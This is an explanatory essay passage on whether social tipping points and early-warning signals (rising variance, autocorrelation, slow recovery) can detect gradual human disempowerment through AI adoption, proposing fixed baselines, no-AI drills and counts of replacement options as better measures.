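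Field studies have sometimes found no tipping point where one was expected. Many campaigns against female genital cutting have assumed that families follow the custom because others do and because it affects their daughters' marriage prospects. If so, cutting should be either very common or very rare in any one community. In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015), Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested this prediction in 45 Sudanese communities. They found communities at many levels in between, with no gap to suggest a tipping point.

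This matters for policy because campaigners had organised public declarations, hoping that if enough families signed, the rest would follow. Vogt told the University of Zurich that such a declaration could have little effect on the remaining families, who have private reasons for continuing. According to a World Bank blog post, differences between individuals and households account for 87 per cent of the variation in whether the practice persists in West Africa. Some tipping could still occur if families have very different thresholds, but it would be harder to trigger and predict.

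In *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), Manjana Milkoreit, who studies the politics of climate change, criticises the wider use of the term "social tipping point". She argues that researchers often apply it too early, without defining it or showing that a change feeds itself. The term is hopeful in this field because a social tipping point would bring fast change for little effort, so it is tempting to see one in any trend that speeds up.

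Robert Kopp and colleagues make a related argument in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, published online in 2024. They say that the term covers too many different processes, and that a distant, uncertain threshold does not help people decide how to respond to damage already happening. The same criticism applies to gradual disempowerment, because a regulator who waits for proof of a tipping point in AI use may neglect a town that can no longer run its own benefits system.

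### Slow recovery as an early warning

If a system has a tipping point, warning signs may appear before it gets there. As the system nears that point, it recovers more slowly from disturbances because the forces that pull it back weaken. The effects of each disturbance last longer and add to those of the next, which raises the system's variance and its autocorrelation, or how closely each reading resembles the one before.

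Take a city that records every year how well its staff handle claims without AI, as a distance $x$ from the normal score. Part of the distance carries over to the next year, and new random events add to it:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\text{noise variance}}{1-\varphi^2}$$

The autocorrelation equals $\varphi$. If the noise has a variance of 1, slower recovery has these effects:

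| Share of a disturbance that fades each year | What is left of a 10-point drop after three years | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 points | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 5.1 points | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 points | 0.9 | 5.3 |

The average score does not change in this example, so an observer who looked only at the average would miss the growing fragility.

Experiments show that warning signals can appear before a tipping point. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012), Annelies Veraart and colleagues exposed cyanobacteria to increasing light and repeatedly diluted them. The population recovered more slowly as it neared collapse. In *Early warnings of regime shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a Michigan lake and compared it with a nearby lake. They reported that signals appeared more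 than a year before the food web had finished changing. In both experiments, the researchers knew which change to expect and took frequent measurements.

### Why the signals often mislead

Rising variance and autocorrelation can have harmless causes. If a statistical office halves the size of a survey, sampling error increases the variance of the results. If it starts publishing three-year averages, autocorrelation rises because neighbouring figures share data. Variance can also fall for reasons unrelated to stability. For example, the share of code that AI writes cannot move much once it is above 90 per cent.

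Evidence from past collapses can exaggerate how well early warning signals work. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point but occasionally collapsed by chance. When they selected only the populations that had collapsed, the records often showed apparent warning signals. A researcher who studies famous collapses makes the same selection and may conclude that the signals predicted them.

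The useful measure of a warning signal is how often a collapse follows it, which can be low even when a signal precedes most collapses. Suppose 5 of 100 public agencies are close to a tipping point, and a warning test detects 80 per cent of them but gives a false alarm for 20 per cent of the rest. It flags 4 agencies correctly and 19 wrongly, so only about one in six flagged agencies is close to a tipping point.

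Estimating the date of a collapse is even harder. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures going back to 1870 to estimate that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse between 2025 and 2095. When Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues made this kind of forecast using different records of the same currents, they got dates from 2050 to 8065 (*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, 2024).

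Some collapses give no warning, because a large enough shock can push a system past its tipping point while it is still recovering quickly from small ones. Using recovery speed as a warning sign also assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the speed of recovery. That may not hold for AI. The share of Anthropic's research that AI led rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, less time than many organisations need to recruit and train a specialist.

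### Four years of AI statistics

Yearly series of social statistics are far too short for these methods. Through the end of 2026, such a series has at most four full-year values since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which gives only three pairs of neighbouring years for calculating autocorrelation.

The city in the example would need roughly 100 yearly readings from before the change and another 100 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.8. If a disturbance takes years to fade, the city would still need decades of data even with weekly readings, because each week's score would be almost the same as the last.

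Variance is no easier to use. Even if nothing had changed and each year's value were independent of the last, the variance over four years would be at least double that of the previous four years about 29 per cent of the time. An analyst who checked ten such statistics would expect about three false alarms.

The official US labour share has quarterly figures since 1947, enough for a serious analysis. But a warning signal in it would suggest only that the labour share was becoming less stable, which could happen without any change in people's influence. Daily records from inside companies, such as how long staff take to fix an AI system's mistakes, offer more readings and often track things that recover faster from disturbances. They are the most promising place to try these methods, unless the company replaces its AI system every few months, which would restart the series each time.

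### Losing influence without a tipping point

A loss can be serious and hard to reverse without any threshold. A council that sells one playing field a year crosses no critical point, but after 20 years it may have no fields left, and most of the land will have houses on it. The loss is hard to reverse because buying the land back would cost much more than the council earned by selling it, not because the sales were self-reinforcing.

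Human skill can disappear in the same way. Suppose a benefits office has 200 people who can process claims without AI, and 5 per cent of those remaining retire or fall out of practice each year. The office can train five replacements a year, and each needs three years of training. If it acts later, recovery takes longer:

| Years before the office acts | People who can work without AI | Years needed to get back to 200, with no further losses |
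|---|---|---|
| 5 | 155 | 11 |
| 10 | 120 | 18 |

This decline does not speed up, and no early-warning signal would detect it. The office could still end up with too few people to keep payments going in an emergency. As with the radiologists, managers can use the workload to set a minimum staffing level. The research on oil states also suggests that harm can begin with the first steps, without revenue reaching a critical level.

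Monitoring for this kind of loss should begin with a fixed baseline. Hillebrand warns in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020) that people who wait for clear tipping points may overlook small changes that gradually alter their idea of what is healthy. If the benefits office compared each year only with the year before, it would see a 5 per cent fall each time and might come to regard that as normal, even though after a decade the fall from the first year would be 40 per cent.

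The time it takes to reverse a handover to AI should be recorded separately. A city could use its yearly drill without AI to time how long staff take to get back to 90 per cent of normal output, rather than wait for random disturbances. If that takes 3 days in the first year, then 5, 8 and 14 in the following years, the city is losing its ability to cope without AI, whether or not a tipping point lies ahead. Running the drill in 20 offices would help to separate a real trend from one bad week. Staff will get better at drills with practice, so some offices should hold their first one in a later year for comparison.

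Recovery time measures only a return to human work, and a society may have other options. Anderies and colleagues measure the resilience of societies and the planet together by the share of available paths that still lead to an acceptable future. A ministry could similarly list the realistic ways to replace its AI system, such as retraining staff, changing supplier or returning to older software. If it had four in 2026 and one in 2030, it would have lost influence over the system even if every claim had arrived on time. A simple count doesn't distinguish a cheap option from a ruinous one, so the list should include what each would cost and how long it would take.
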